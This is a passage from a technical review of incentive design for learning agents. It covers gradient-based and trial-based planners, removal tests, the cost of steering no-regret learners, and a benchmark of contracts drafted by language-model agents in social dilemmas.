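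### Looking one update ahead

Baumann and colleagues' planner instead calculates how its payments will change the agents' next update. The derivation has three steps:

1. Agent i follows the gradient of its total expected reward, so its parameters change by Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ). Here Vᵢ is its expected reward from the game, Vᵢᵖ is its expected payment from the planner, ηᵢ is its learning rate, and ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to θᵢ.
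2. The planner wants to maximise welfare V after all the agents have updated. If the updates are small, this is approximately V + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢV, where V and ∇ᵢV are calculated at the agents' current parameters.
3. The planner differentiates this expression with respect to its own parameters, θₚ. Current welfare does not depend on them, and neither do ∇ᵢV and the part of the update that comes from the game. Only Vᵢᵖ does.

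This leaves the gradient

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV,

and the planner takes a small step in that direction. For each agent, the expression multiplies the effect of a change in the payments on the agent's next update by the effect of that update on welfare.

In the running example, suppose the planner pays x to any agent that cooperates. Each unit of x increases the slope of an agent's reward in its own parameter by p(1 − p), and the slope of welfare in that parameter is 2p(1 − p). Multiplying these two quantities by the learning rate η and summing over both agents gives the planner's gradient in x, 4η[p(1 − p)]². At p = 0.25 and the learning rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, this is about 0.0014, so the planner now has a weak incentive to raise x.

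The planner must therefore give its spending a very small weight. Baumann and colleagues subtract α times a measure of the size of the expected payments, which in this example rises by about 0.35 for each unit of x. At full weight, the planner would never pay. They set α to 0.0002, which makes the penalty about a twentieth of the gain. LIO also needs a small weight because it too looks only one update ahead.

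In the experiments, agents with one parameter each started at 25 per cent cooperation and played for 4,000 episodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation, and greed and fear in the modified game soon fell below zero, so cooperation was in each agent's own interest, as the equilibrium test requires. By the end, both agents cooperated in 98.7 per cent of rounds on average over ten runs, compared with 0.004 per cent without a planner. The agents kept learning throughout, so cooperation also passed the continued-learning test while the planner was active. A version with ten agents gave similar results.

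### What the planner has to know

These results depend on the planner having direct access to every agent's policy parameters and gradients and calculating expected rewards exactly. Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that estimated these values from sampled play, and one that could only redistribute reward among the agents. Each entry in the table below gives the rate of mutual cooperation, with the average additional reward per round in brackets.

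| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Exact values, redistribution only | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Estimated values | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

Estimation hurt the planner's results most in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The planner has to estimate both factors in its gradient and then multiply them, so errors in either one distort the payments. Using estimates, it intervened far more and achieved less. Even in Stag Hunt, where cooperation stayed high, its incentives averaged 4.89 per round, more than the 4 by which full cooperation raises welfare. Baumann and colleagues suggest that imperfect incentives work better in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

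Baumann and colleagues propose that a planner without access to the agents' parameters could fit a model of each agent's policy to its observed actions, but they do not test this. They also note that agents may have reasons to conceal how they work.

Baumann's thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the planner from matrix games to a small version of the Coin Game. Each of the two agents gains 1 for any coin it takes, but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. If both take every coin, they average zero. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, total reward rose above zero, but the size of the gain varied widely and no run reached full cooperation. The planner still had exact value functions and saw everything the agents did, so missing information cannot explain the poor results. Baumann describes the training as brittle.

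### Why redistribution worked in Chicken but not always in Stag Hunt

A planner limited to redistribution can take reward from a lone defector and give it to the cooperator, but it cannot reward or punish both agents when they act alike. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this limit matters little in Chicken, where neither player wants mutual defection and the planner mainly has to prevent one agent from exploiting the other. In Stag Hunt, one-sided outcomes are already unattractive, so the most effective intervention is to raise the reward for mutual cooperation and lower it for mutual defection, which redistribution cannot do.

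This is a hypothesis about learning, because a suitable transfer exists in Stag Hunt. In the paper's version, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so a transfer above 1 from defector to cooperator makes cooperation dominant, and the planner could transfer up to 3. The planner has to learn to make such a transfer before the agents stop cooperating. At 25 per cent cooperation, the payoffs in Stag Hunt push learners towards defection. In Chicken, with greed of 0.5 and fear of −1, the payoffs at first push learners towards cooperation, and a transfer above 0.5 is enough to keep them cooperating.

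The planner's own signal also weakens in Stag Hunt as the agents cooperate less. Expected welfare is 2 + 4p₁p₂, so increasing one agent's probability of cooperating raises welfare at a rate of 4 times its partner's probability. That rate is 1 at the start and only 0.2 once the partner cooperates 5 per cent of the time, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always 2. A planner that starts too slowly in Stag Hunt therefore gets a weaker and weaker signal to intervene.

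The spread between runs fits this account. Cooperation in Stag Hunt averaged 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Ten runs would give these figures if seven reached about 99 per cent cooperation and three ended in mutual defection.

### Incentives for larger games

Yang and colleagues' MetaGrad method extended the approach to games with many states. The planner's incentive function is a neural network that takes the state of the game and all the agents' actions as input. The output can be a reward for each type of action or something less direct, such as a set of tax rates, as long as the planner can calculate how a small change in the output would alter the agents' rewards.

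As in LIO, the agents update under a fixed incentive function and then play another episode. The planner computes how different incentives would have changed welfare in that episode. MetaGrad allows several updates (M) before the extra episode. The planner's gradient is called a meta-gradient because it is taken through the agents' own gradient steps. Baumann and colleagues' planner uses the agents' old policies to approximate welfare after the update, whereas MetaGrad measures it with the new policies. The agents also use the extra episode for their next update.

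Looking several updates ahead lets the planner account for effects that build up. In the running example, take an agent that cooperates half the time, has a learning rate of 1 and receives 0.5 for cooperating. A small increase in the payment raises the agent's parameter by 0.25 times that increase after one update and by about 0.50 times after two. A planner that looked two updates ahead could therefore give its costs more weight and still find it worthwhile to pay. However, in all of Yang and colleagues' experiments the planner looked only one update ahead (M = 1), so they did not test whether looking further ahead helps in practice.

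They tested Escape Room with five agents, two of whom had to pull the lever, and with ten agents, five of whom had to. Incentives could range from 0 to 2. Over eight runs, MetaGrad converged to a total reward, minus incentives, of about 26 in the smaller game and 40 in the larger. These are the best possible totals, since each agent at the lever loses 1 and needs an incentive slightly above 1 to pull it. In a two-agent version, the planner also learned to stop giving incentives to the agent that left through the door.

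In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used two agents, a small map and ten runs per method. With their planner, one agent learned to clean for the incentives while the other ate apples, and welfare came close to that of a single controller acting for both. With an ordinary reinforcement learner as planner, both agents competed for apples and welfare stayed low. Yang and colleagues also extended Baumann and colleagues' method to Escape Room and report that it became numerically unstable.

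MetaGrad needs the agents' parameters and gradients too. Yang and colleagues say that a planner could instead use models fitted to the agents' behaviour, as one version of LIO does, but in their experiments the planner had direct access to the parameters and gradients.

### Planners that learn by trial

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, without differentiating through the agents. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner does not observe the agents' skill levels.

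The argument about the missing signal does not fully apply here. The agents observe the tax rates before they work, so a trained agent can respond to a new rate within the same episode. The planner's goal also includes equality, which taxes affect immediately by changing the distribution of income. Yang and colleagues add that these agents earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always receives some feedback. In Escape Room, incentives that are slightly too small may produce no reward.

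The main difficulty is instability. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the agents' learning problem changes whenever the planner changes its policy, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the cost of labour gradually, and then taxes, which were nearly random at first. The planner began to learn in earnest once the agents had learned to respond to many different tax rates. MOCA uses random contracts for a similar purpose.

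In a simple economy with one decision per agent, the planner found nearly the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal there. In the larger economy, Zheng and colleagues report the following improvements over the Saez taxes, with ten runs per condition:

| Planner's goal | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' utilities, weighted towards those with low incomes | over 8% | over 2% |
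| Equality multiplied by productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

These gains took about a billion training samples. They held up even though high earners learned to concentrate their income in particular years so that more of it was taxed at low rates.

Yang and colleagues ran MetaGrad on a smaller map of this economy, with four runs per method, and reported higher welfare than an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner achieved. MetaGrad did not need the staged training, in which agents first learn without taxes. When they used staged training anyway, MetaGrad still achieved higher welfare, but welfare in one run dropped abruptly late in training.

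One of these runs also showed a drawback of looking only one update ahead. By episode 1,300, the planner had taxed skilled agents heavily enough to make incomes almost equal, and its score peaked. The agents then worked much less and were least active around episode 8,900. The planner changed its taxes, and output recovered by episode 100,000. Equality had risen at once, but output fell over many updates, so the planner could not foresee the fall.

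### Language models as planners

A planner can also propose incentives, let the agents learn under them, and use the results to choose its next proposal. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the planner. Each prompt described the game and listed earlier proposals with their results, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

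The tests used Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents each, and a version of Escape Room with five agents and three levers, only one of which worked at a time. In Harvest, the planner set a tax on apples that depended on how many an agent had recently taken. In Cleanup, it set incentives for harvesting, cleaning and all other actions. The table shows how many evaluation steps each method needed before its choices settled, and the planner's payoff at that point, averaged over ten runs. The simple ε-greedy method mostly repeats the best proposal so far and sometimes tries another.

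| Planner | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 after 36,000 | 35.6 after 90,000 | 25.3 after 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 after 51,000 | 39.2 after 89,000 | 24.4 after 34 |
| AI Economist | 44.7 after 984,000 | 43.9 after 2,465,000 | 23.5 after 5,050 |
| ε-greedy | 44.0 after 587,000 | 38.2 after 2,003,000 | 24.0 after 4,840 |
| MetaGrad | 16.5, not converged | 16.4, not converged | 2.5, not converged |

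The language models needed far fewer trials, but the AI Economist eventually did better in Cleanup. The best incentive for cleaning in that game was high, but the language models tended to avoid extreme values and make small changes to what they had already tried. Much of their advantage came from prior knowledge, since they did significantly worse without a description of the game.

The step counts leave out the play in which agents learned to respond to each proposal. Gasztowtt and colleagues report that the trends were the same when they included it. The comparison puts MetaGrad at a disadvantage because it had only one episode of agent learning per proposal, while the other methods let the agents converge. Its poor results therefore don't contradict its earlier success in Escape Room. In Harvest and Cleanup, the researchers also reset the agents for each new proposal. This identifies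 incentives that work once agents have adapted to them, but doesn't show how agents and planner would behave if both kept adapting.

Another of their tests suggests that these games are easy for a planner. When they removed all of the planner's observations, the AI Economist did no worse in its own economy, and MetaGrad did no worse in Escape Room. A fixed set of payments was evidently enough in both cases. A planner that responds to what it observes might do better than fixed payments in a game that changes more.

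*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for both the planner and the taxpayers. One hundred copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played workers with different skills and biographies and chose how many hours to work. Another copy proposed changes to the tax rates once a year. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best known welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90 per cent with years of 128 steps. Longer years did not help. Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a change, so a planner that revised its taxes sooner was judging them before the workers had finished adjusting.

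With seven tax brackets, the model's taxes gave 93 per cent more welfare than current US federal rates, and a search that started from the model's solution and tested small changes gave 114 per cent more. Saez tax schedules performed better than the model's in the paper's direct comparisons, although the abstract claims an improvement over them.

The principal that Molina Concha and colleagues described in 2026 also lets the agents learn fully under each proposal. Methods of this kind need no access to the agents' parameters, but the agents must learn again each time the proposal changes, which is not always practical.

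### The planner's goal and its authority

A planner that maximises the sum of rewards can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no planner. Suppose agent 1 can clean a river at a cost of 1, which gives agent 2 a reward of 3. Without incentives, agent 1 doesn't clean and both get 0. The planner can get the river cleaned either by paying agent 1 a bonus of 1.1 for cleaning or by fining it 1.1 for not cleaning. The game's own rewards total 2 in both cases, but under the fine agent 1 gets −1 instead of 0.

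Agent 1 ends up with 0.1 under the payment and −1 under the fine. A planner that counts only rewards from the game is indifferent between the two. One that also tries to keep its interventions small prefers the fine, because agent 1 never has to pay it. Agent 1 could have refused these terms in a contract, but the planner can impose them without anyone's consent.

A designer could require that every agent do at least as well as it would without the planner, much as Molina Concha and colleagues required that recruits earn at least zero. The rewards could still be very unequal. In MetaGrad's solution to Escape Room, the agents at the lever finish just above zero, while each agent that leaves through the door gets 10.

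The choice of goal also affects which policy looks best. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the Saez taxes always beat the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often did better on equality multiplied by productivity, especially with ten agents. Neither ranking is more correct, and the agents had no say in which goal the planner used. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future system like this to increase inequality and use its results to hide that decision.

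Baumann notes that agents may disagree about what is fair even when everyone's payoffs are known. For learning among agents with partly conflicting interests, he suggests a weaker target, which is an outcome that no alternative would improve for all of them. This excludes obvious waste, but it doesn't protect the agent that cleans the river under threat of a fine. If only rewards from the game count, the one alternative is to leave the river dirty, which would be worse for agent 2, so making the first agent clean it still meets the target.

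Letting the agents choose the planner gives them some control over its goal. Karten and colleagues tested this by having workers vote each year on who should set the taxes. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of each new policy. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility at around 8,000 dollars, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. The two could impose these taxes by majority vote, whereas a contract would have needed the third worker's agreement.

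## What happens when the incentives shrink or stop

Payments to a group of learning agents can fall to zero because someone switches the mechanism off, which restores the original payoffs, or because the mechanism stays in force but the agents do nothing that triggers a payment. The payment record looks the same in both cases, but an agent that tries defecting is fined only in the second.

### Switching the planner off

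In the 2018 removal test by Baumann and colleagues, two agents kept learning after the planner stopped paying them. The table shows the rate of mutual cooperation over ten runs, with welfare per round in brackets.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4,000 episodes with no planner | 0.004% (2.02) | 3.7% (5.44) | 0.004% (2.00) |
| After 4,000 episodes with the planner | 98.7% (5.98) | 99.0% (6.00) | 99.1% (5.96) |
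| After 4,000 more without it | 0.48% (2.60) | 53.8% (5.73) | 99.6% (5.99) |

The collapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma was predictable, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there without payments, but a little cooperation remained. Welfare in this game is 2 plus twice the sum of the agents' probabilities of cooperating, so a welfare of 2.60 means these probabilities still summed to 0.3. If the agents had been equally cooperative in every run, they would have cooperated together more than 2 per cent of the time. In some runs, then, one agent must have kept cooperating for longer than its partner, which exploited it meanwhile.

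In this version of Chicken, an agent gets 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of an agent's reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is 1 − 1.5q. Near full cooperation, this slope is about −0.5. The incentive to defect is then half as strong as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation decays more slowly.

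The 53.8 per cent figure was probably measured partway through that decay. Mutual cooperation never occurs in the two equilibria where neither agent randomises, and it occurs 44 per cent of the time in the equilibrium where both randomise. The standard deviation across runs was 29.4 points, whereas a mixture of runs at 0 and 100 per cent would have given about 50. Many runs had evidently stopped in between, and a longer test might well have found less cooperation.

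In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the slope is 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above one half. Both agents were far above that threshold when the planner stopped, so their own rewards pushed cooperation slightly higher. The planner could have stopped much earlier. If both agents cooperate with probability p, any payment for cooperating above 1 − 2p keeps p rising. The payment must exceed 0.5 at the starting point of 25 per cent, and none is needed once p passes one half.

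A removal test may need to run longer for agents that learn from their whole history. An agent in the running example might add up what each action would have earned so far and favour the one with the higher total. After 4,000 rounds under a fine of 1.5 for defecting, cooperation's total would be 2,000 higher. Once the fine ends, that gap would shrink by 1 per round, so the agent would favour cooperation for another 2,000 rounds. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in inferring an agent's preferences from its response to payments, since past payments keep affecting what it does.

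### A fine that nobody pays

The planner was giving out almost no rewards or punishments by the time Baumann and colleagues switched it off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, once the agents cooperated reliably, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection instead.

The planner could use either a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating or a fine of 1.5 for defecting. Both change the slope of an agent's reward from −1 to +0.5, so the learners respond identically. But the planner gives the bonus whenever an agent cooperates and collects the fine only when an agent defects.

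| Probability of cooperating | Average bonus per agent | Average fine per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 99% | 1.485 | 0.015 |

The planner incurs a small penalty for any reward it gives or takes away, so it favours bonuses while cooperation is rare and fines once cooperation is common. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken need continued but only occasional intervention. By the end of its active period the planner was giving or taking little reward, yet cooperation collapsed once the planner was removed, so the threat of punishment must have been keeping the agents cooperating. Gifts in Stag Hunt also dwindled, but there the game itself sustained cooperation.

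A planner that keeps learning may lower an unused fine. With the learning rate and cost weight from these experiments, raising the fine by one unit gains the planner about 0.04[p(1 − p)]² through the agents' next update and costs it about 0.00028(1 − p). At 90 per cent cooperation the gain is eleven times the cost, but at 99.5 per cent the cost is larger, so the planner starts to lower the fine. If the fine drops below 1, the agents begin to defect more, and the planner has a reason to raise it again. This follows from the update rule, but Baumann and colleagues do not report it.

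### The lowest cost of securing an outcome

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz work out the least an outside party must pay to bring about a chosen outcome. The party cannot change the rules, forbid actions or charge anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, so it must observe their actions, and they must believe it will pay. The only assumption about the players is that they avoid dominated strategies.

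When the outcome occurs, the party has to pay each player at least the most that player could gain by deviating alone, so the lowest price of the outcome is the sum of these amounts. The party can also promise payments for other outcomes, which make each player's chosen action dominant but cost nothing if everyone takes their chosen action. An outcome therefore has a price of zero exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

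In the running example, each agent gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so the planner must pay 2 per round to sustain mutual cooperation. This raises welfare before payments from 2 to 6, a gain that exceeds the payments even if the planner counts its spending at full value. In Baumann and colleagues' version of Chicken, the planner must pay only 1 per round. But one agent defecting is already an equilibrium with a welfare of 5.5, so paying 1 to raise welfare to 6 is not worthwhile.

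In Stag Hunt, a planner can bring about mutual cooperation without giving out any reward. In Baumann and colleagues' version, the planner can promise 1.5 to any agent that cooperates while its partner defects. An agent then gets 1.5 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, and 3 instead of 2 by cooperating with a cooperator. Cooperation is dominant, so both agents cooperate and neither receives the 1.5.

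Monderer and Tennenholtz give a similar example in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. This makes the fast provider dominant for agent 1 and the slow one dominant for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the outside party pays nothing.

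This theory does not cover fines, but a credible fine above 1 also removes the cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cost falls from 2 per round indefinitely to nothing because reward can be taken away, a power the agents must either accept in a contract or have imposed on them.

Credibility may also mean something different for learning agents. A simple learner does not understand promises or threats, so an incentive that is not being delivered can influence it only through its past experience of that incentive.

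### Steering with payments that shrink

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to agents that learn. It assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, like those in Kolumbus and colleagues' work, which means each agent's average regret (its shortfall from the best single strategy in hindsight) shrinks towards zero. The planner knows the game and how fast regret shrinks, but not how the agents learn.

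In a one-shot game repeated over many rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the planner picks an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It then pays each agent as follows:

- If everyone plays the target equilibrium, each agent gets a small bonus α.
- If someone deviates, each agent that kept to its target action gets 1 + α.
- An agent that deviates gets nothing.

Suppose two players in a Stag Hunt each get 1 if both hunt and 0.6 if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 0.7. With the incentive, a player that hunts gets 1 + α whatever its partner does, so hunting is better than foraging by more than α.

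In general, keeping to the target earns at least α more than any other action, so an agent that deviates in a share δ of rounds has an average regret of at least αδ. Typical algorithms have an average regret of about 1/√T after T rounds, so δ can be at most about 1/(α√T). A larger bonus costs more, but a smaller one leaves more deviations to compensate for. Setting α to about T^(−1/4) balances the two, so the average payment and the share of deviations both shrink at that rate.

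The total budget still has to grow with the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average payment falls from 0.1 over 10,000 rounds to 0.01 over 100 million, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1 million. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough for every group of no-regret learners. In a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, the agents might play the bad one whenever the current payments allow it. To prevent this for one round, the planner must pay them more than 0.5 combined, so a budget of B runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the agents then return to the bad equilibrium permanently.

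This is consistent with the removal test in Stag Hunt, where a limited period of payments was enough. Those learners followed a gradient that kept them at the good equilibrium, whereas the proof has to cover learners that would leave that equilibrium at the first opportunity.

Shrinking payments cannot sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that always cooperates with a cooperator gives up the 1 per round it could gain by defecting, so its regret keeps growing unless payments make up the difference. For two agents, these payments total 2 per round, the same amount as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory.

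### When the planner sees only the path of play

In a one-shot game, the planner learns everything relevant by observing the actions. In a game with several moves, it may see only the moves the agents made, not what they would have done at points that play never reached. It can then base payments only on the path of play.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that any fixed limit on each payment may then be too low. Their example is a Stag Hunt with n players, in which chance decides who moves and when. Suppose everyone forages and the planner wants them to hunt. If it rewards hunting at a point in the game that is also reached when everyone hunts, it must keep paying after everyone has switched. It could instead pay only where a player hunts and the next one forages, but this happens so rarely that the payment must grow with the number of players.

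Steering becomes possible again if the payment limit can grow with the number of rounds, T. The planner pays everyone a small bonus if all keep to the target. If anyone deviates, the planner pays a large amount to those that kept to it. The large payment grows as T^(1/8), while the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8). Over 100 million rounds, again ignoring constants, the planner must be ready to pay 10 at a time and pays 0.1 on average. That average is ten times as high as in the one-shot game.

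### Unknown payoffs and unknown learning rules

A planner that doesn't know the agents' payoffs cannot tell which outcomes are equilibria. Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve this by using payments to measure preferences. The planner keeps lowering the payment for whatever the agent does most and raising the others, until on average the agent is indifferent. If one action is worth 0.7 to the agent and another 0.3, the average payments settle at 0.8 and 1.2. The difference of 0.4 is how much more the agent values the first action. With several agents, the planner also signals to each one which situation it is in.

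After this measuring phase, the planner steers the agents towards the outcome that is best for it after subtracting payments. The method works for any no-regret learning rule, and falls short of the best achievable average by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4). The planner may keep paying indefinitely if the outcome justifies the payments. In the running example, a planner that maximises welfare minus payments would spend 2 per round to sustain mutual cooperation and net 4, compared with 2 from mutual defection.

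Payments are essential to this result. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers a player that can influence a learner only through its own moves. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs and shows that, whatever method the player uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short in one of them. The player can succeed if it knows enough about the learner, for example that each update increases the learner's payoff and that the learner has only two actions.

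*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) considers a planner that doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only the path of play. The planner measures payoffs in some rounds and steers the players in the rest, using recommended actions as well as payments. Over T rounds, measuring takes up about T^(3/4) of them, which is 1 per cent when T is 100 million. Deviations shrink roughly as T^(−1/4) and average payments as T^(−1/8).

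In 20 runs of the method on the Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, the players followed recommendations after the first few updates. From then on, the planner no longer had to compensate anyone for a partner's deviation and paid only a shrinking bonus. The recommendations took longer to settle on hunting. The compensation is a clear example of a dormant incentive, although cooperation is already an equilibrium in this game.

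These guarantees depend on Yorulmaz and Başar's assumption that an agent learns separately in each context the planner announces, so that payments in measuring rounds do not affect its behaviour in steering rounds. An agent that ignored the announcements would learn from both kinds of round together.

The no-regret assumption may also be wrong. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, point out that people give too much weight to recent experience, and that many policy-based learning methods aren't guaranteed to be no-regret. They study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards, as with the one-parameter learners. The planner knows the game and has a finite list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct. It can practise on simulations of each rule, but gets only one run with the real agents.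 Its payments therefore depend on the whole history of the run, which gradually shows which rule the agents follow. Huang, Thoma and colleagues judge the planner by the agents' final policy and the total cost of steering.

### Exploration, new agents and changed payoffs

Baumann et al. and Yorulmaz and Başar observed payments fading while the same two agents kept playing a game with fixed payoffs. They did not test how well a dormant incentive works when the agents or the game change, but simple calculations suggest some answers.

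Exploration keeps a fine effective even when agents rarely incur it. An agent that defects in 2 per cent of rounds to explore pays an average of 0.03 per round under a fine of 1.5, and keeps learning that defection earns less than cooperation. If someone secretly withdraws the fine, the agent discovers by exploring that defection now earns 4 instead of 2.5. An agent that never explores would keep cooperating, so it could seem to pass the removal test even though cooperation was no longer in its interest.

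In Stag Hunt, exploration can also undo cooperation after the planner's incentives stop. In the high-risk version that Wang and colleagues used, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts more than 11/12 of the time. Agents that forage at random more often than one round in twelve would push each other back to foraging. A standing promise to compensate lone hunters would prevent this, but the planner would have to pay compensation regularly.

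Cooperation can survive the arrival of a new agent in the milder Stag Hunt that Baumann and colleagues used. Suppose a newcomer that cooperates 25 per cent of the time joins a partner that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, with no planner and a learning rate of 1. After six updates the newcomer cooperates more than half the time, while the partner hardly changes because its policy is close to certain. But if newcomers replace both agents, they drift to mutual defection. A promise left in force would steer them towards cooperation, as would a dormant fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

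Changed payoffs are a greater threat because a fine that is never charged can become too small without anyone noticing. Suppose the temptation payoff in the running example rises from 4 to 5 while the fine stays at 1.5. The slope of an agent's reward becomes 0.5 − q, so two reliable cooperators start to move towards defection. As in Chicken, one of them usually ends up defecting while the other cooperates. A planner that is still learning can raise the fine once agents start to defect, but under a fixed rule the fine stays too small.

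The closest experimental evidence comes from a 2026 study by Altmann and colleagues, in which the incentives stayed active but the rewards changed during training. Cooperation under LIO's learned incentives deteriorated in three of four settings. A planner might adapt a long-unused fine even less well, because it would have few recent defections to learn from.

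## Contracts between language-model agents

The learners in the earlier experiments had to play many episodes before a payment changed their behaviour, but a language model can read a contract's terms and work out how to respond before its first move. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues used this ability in their CoopEval benchmark to compare contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation, testing the same models under each.

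### Drafting, voting and signing

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They met in every possible combination in four games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to its partner;
- a Public Goods game with three players, in which contributing costs a player 0.5 and gives each of the others 0.5;
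- a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns;
- a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. If not, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than it and the other gets 2 less than it.

Under the contract mechanism, play had four stages:

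1. Each agent drafted a contract that set one whole number for each action. With a positive number, anyone who took that action would receive that many points from the other players. With a negative number, it would pay them.
2. The agents saw all the drafts and approved as many as they liked. The draft with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign the winning draft, which took effect only if everyone signed.
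4. The agents played the game, with the payments added if the contract was in force.

The language models decided for themselves which behaviour the contract should reward, whereas in the earlier experiments with reinforcement learners the designers decided this. The models had few options, though, because each game had only two or four actions.

Under repetition, agents played the same partners repeatedly, with a stated 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' records. One version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners. Under mediation, an agent could let a mediator with publicly known rules choose its move. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both agents if both used it, but defect for an agent that used it alone. The agents drafted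 mediators and voted on them, much as they did with contracts.

In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | not calculated |
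| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.999 |

Contracts did better than mediation in the equal mix largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, and they caution that the results for a single combination may not be statistically significant. They left gifting to future work, so the benchmark does not show how much of contracts' advantage comes from making the payments binding.

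### Selection is not learning

The right-hand column comes from a simulation of what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. It uses replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current mix of models, and rescales the shares to sum to 1. If one model consistently earns 1 more than another, an even split between them becomes 99 to 1 after about 46 steps.

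Selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered the average score when there was no mechanism. It favoured models that cooperated successfully with one another when there were contracts, mediation or repetition. The effect was large in the Public Goods game. Repetition moved the equal mix of models only a third of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation, but it moved the mix produced by selection almost all the way.

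The simulation changes the mix of models but not the models themselves, so it doesn't test continued learning. A model that handles contracts badly shrinks to a tiny share of the population without getting better at them, and one that handles them well can't discover a loophole over time. The simulation also reuses the payoffs from the original games, so a lucky result in three repeats counts again at every step.

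The results show that choosing models for their earnings need not undermine cooperation under these mechanisms. This is useful evidence about competition between models, but it leaves open what would happen if developers trained a model further on the rewards it earned under contracts.

### Which contracts the models wrote

Games differ widely in how much more a contract must pay for cooperating than for defecting, and the models' success in drafting contracts roughly follows this amount. The last column gives the share of drafts that made cooperation weakly dominant, meaning that cooperating never gave a lower payoff than another action and sometimes gave a higher one.

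| Game | Difference in payment needed | Successful drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | more than 0.5 | 94% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | more than 1 | 81% |
| Trust Game | at least 10 | 83% for Claude, 50–67% for the others |

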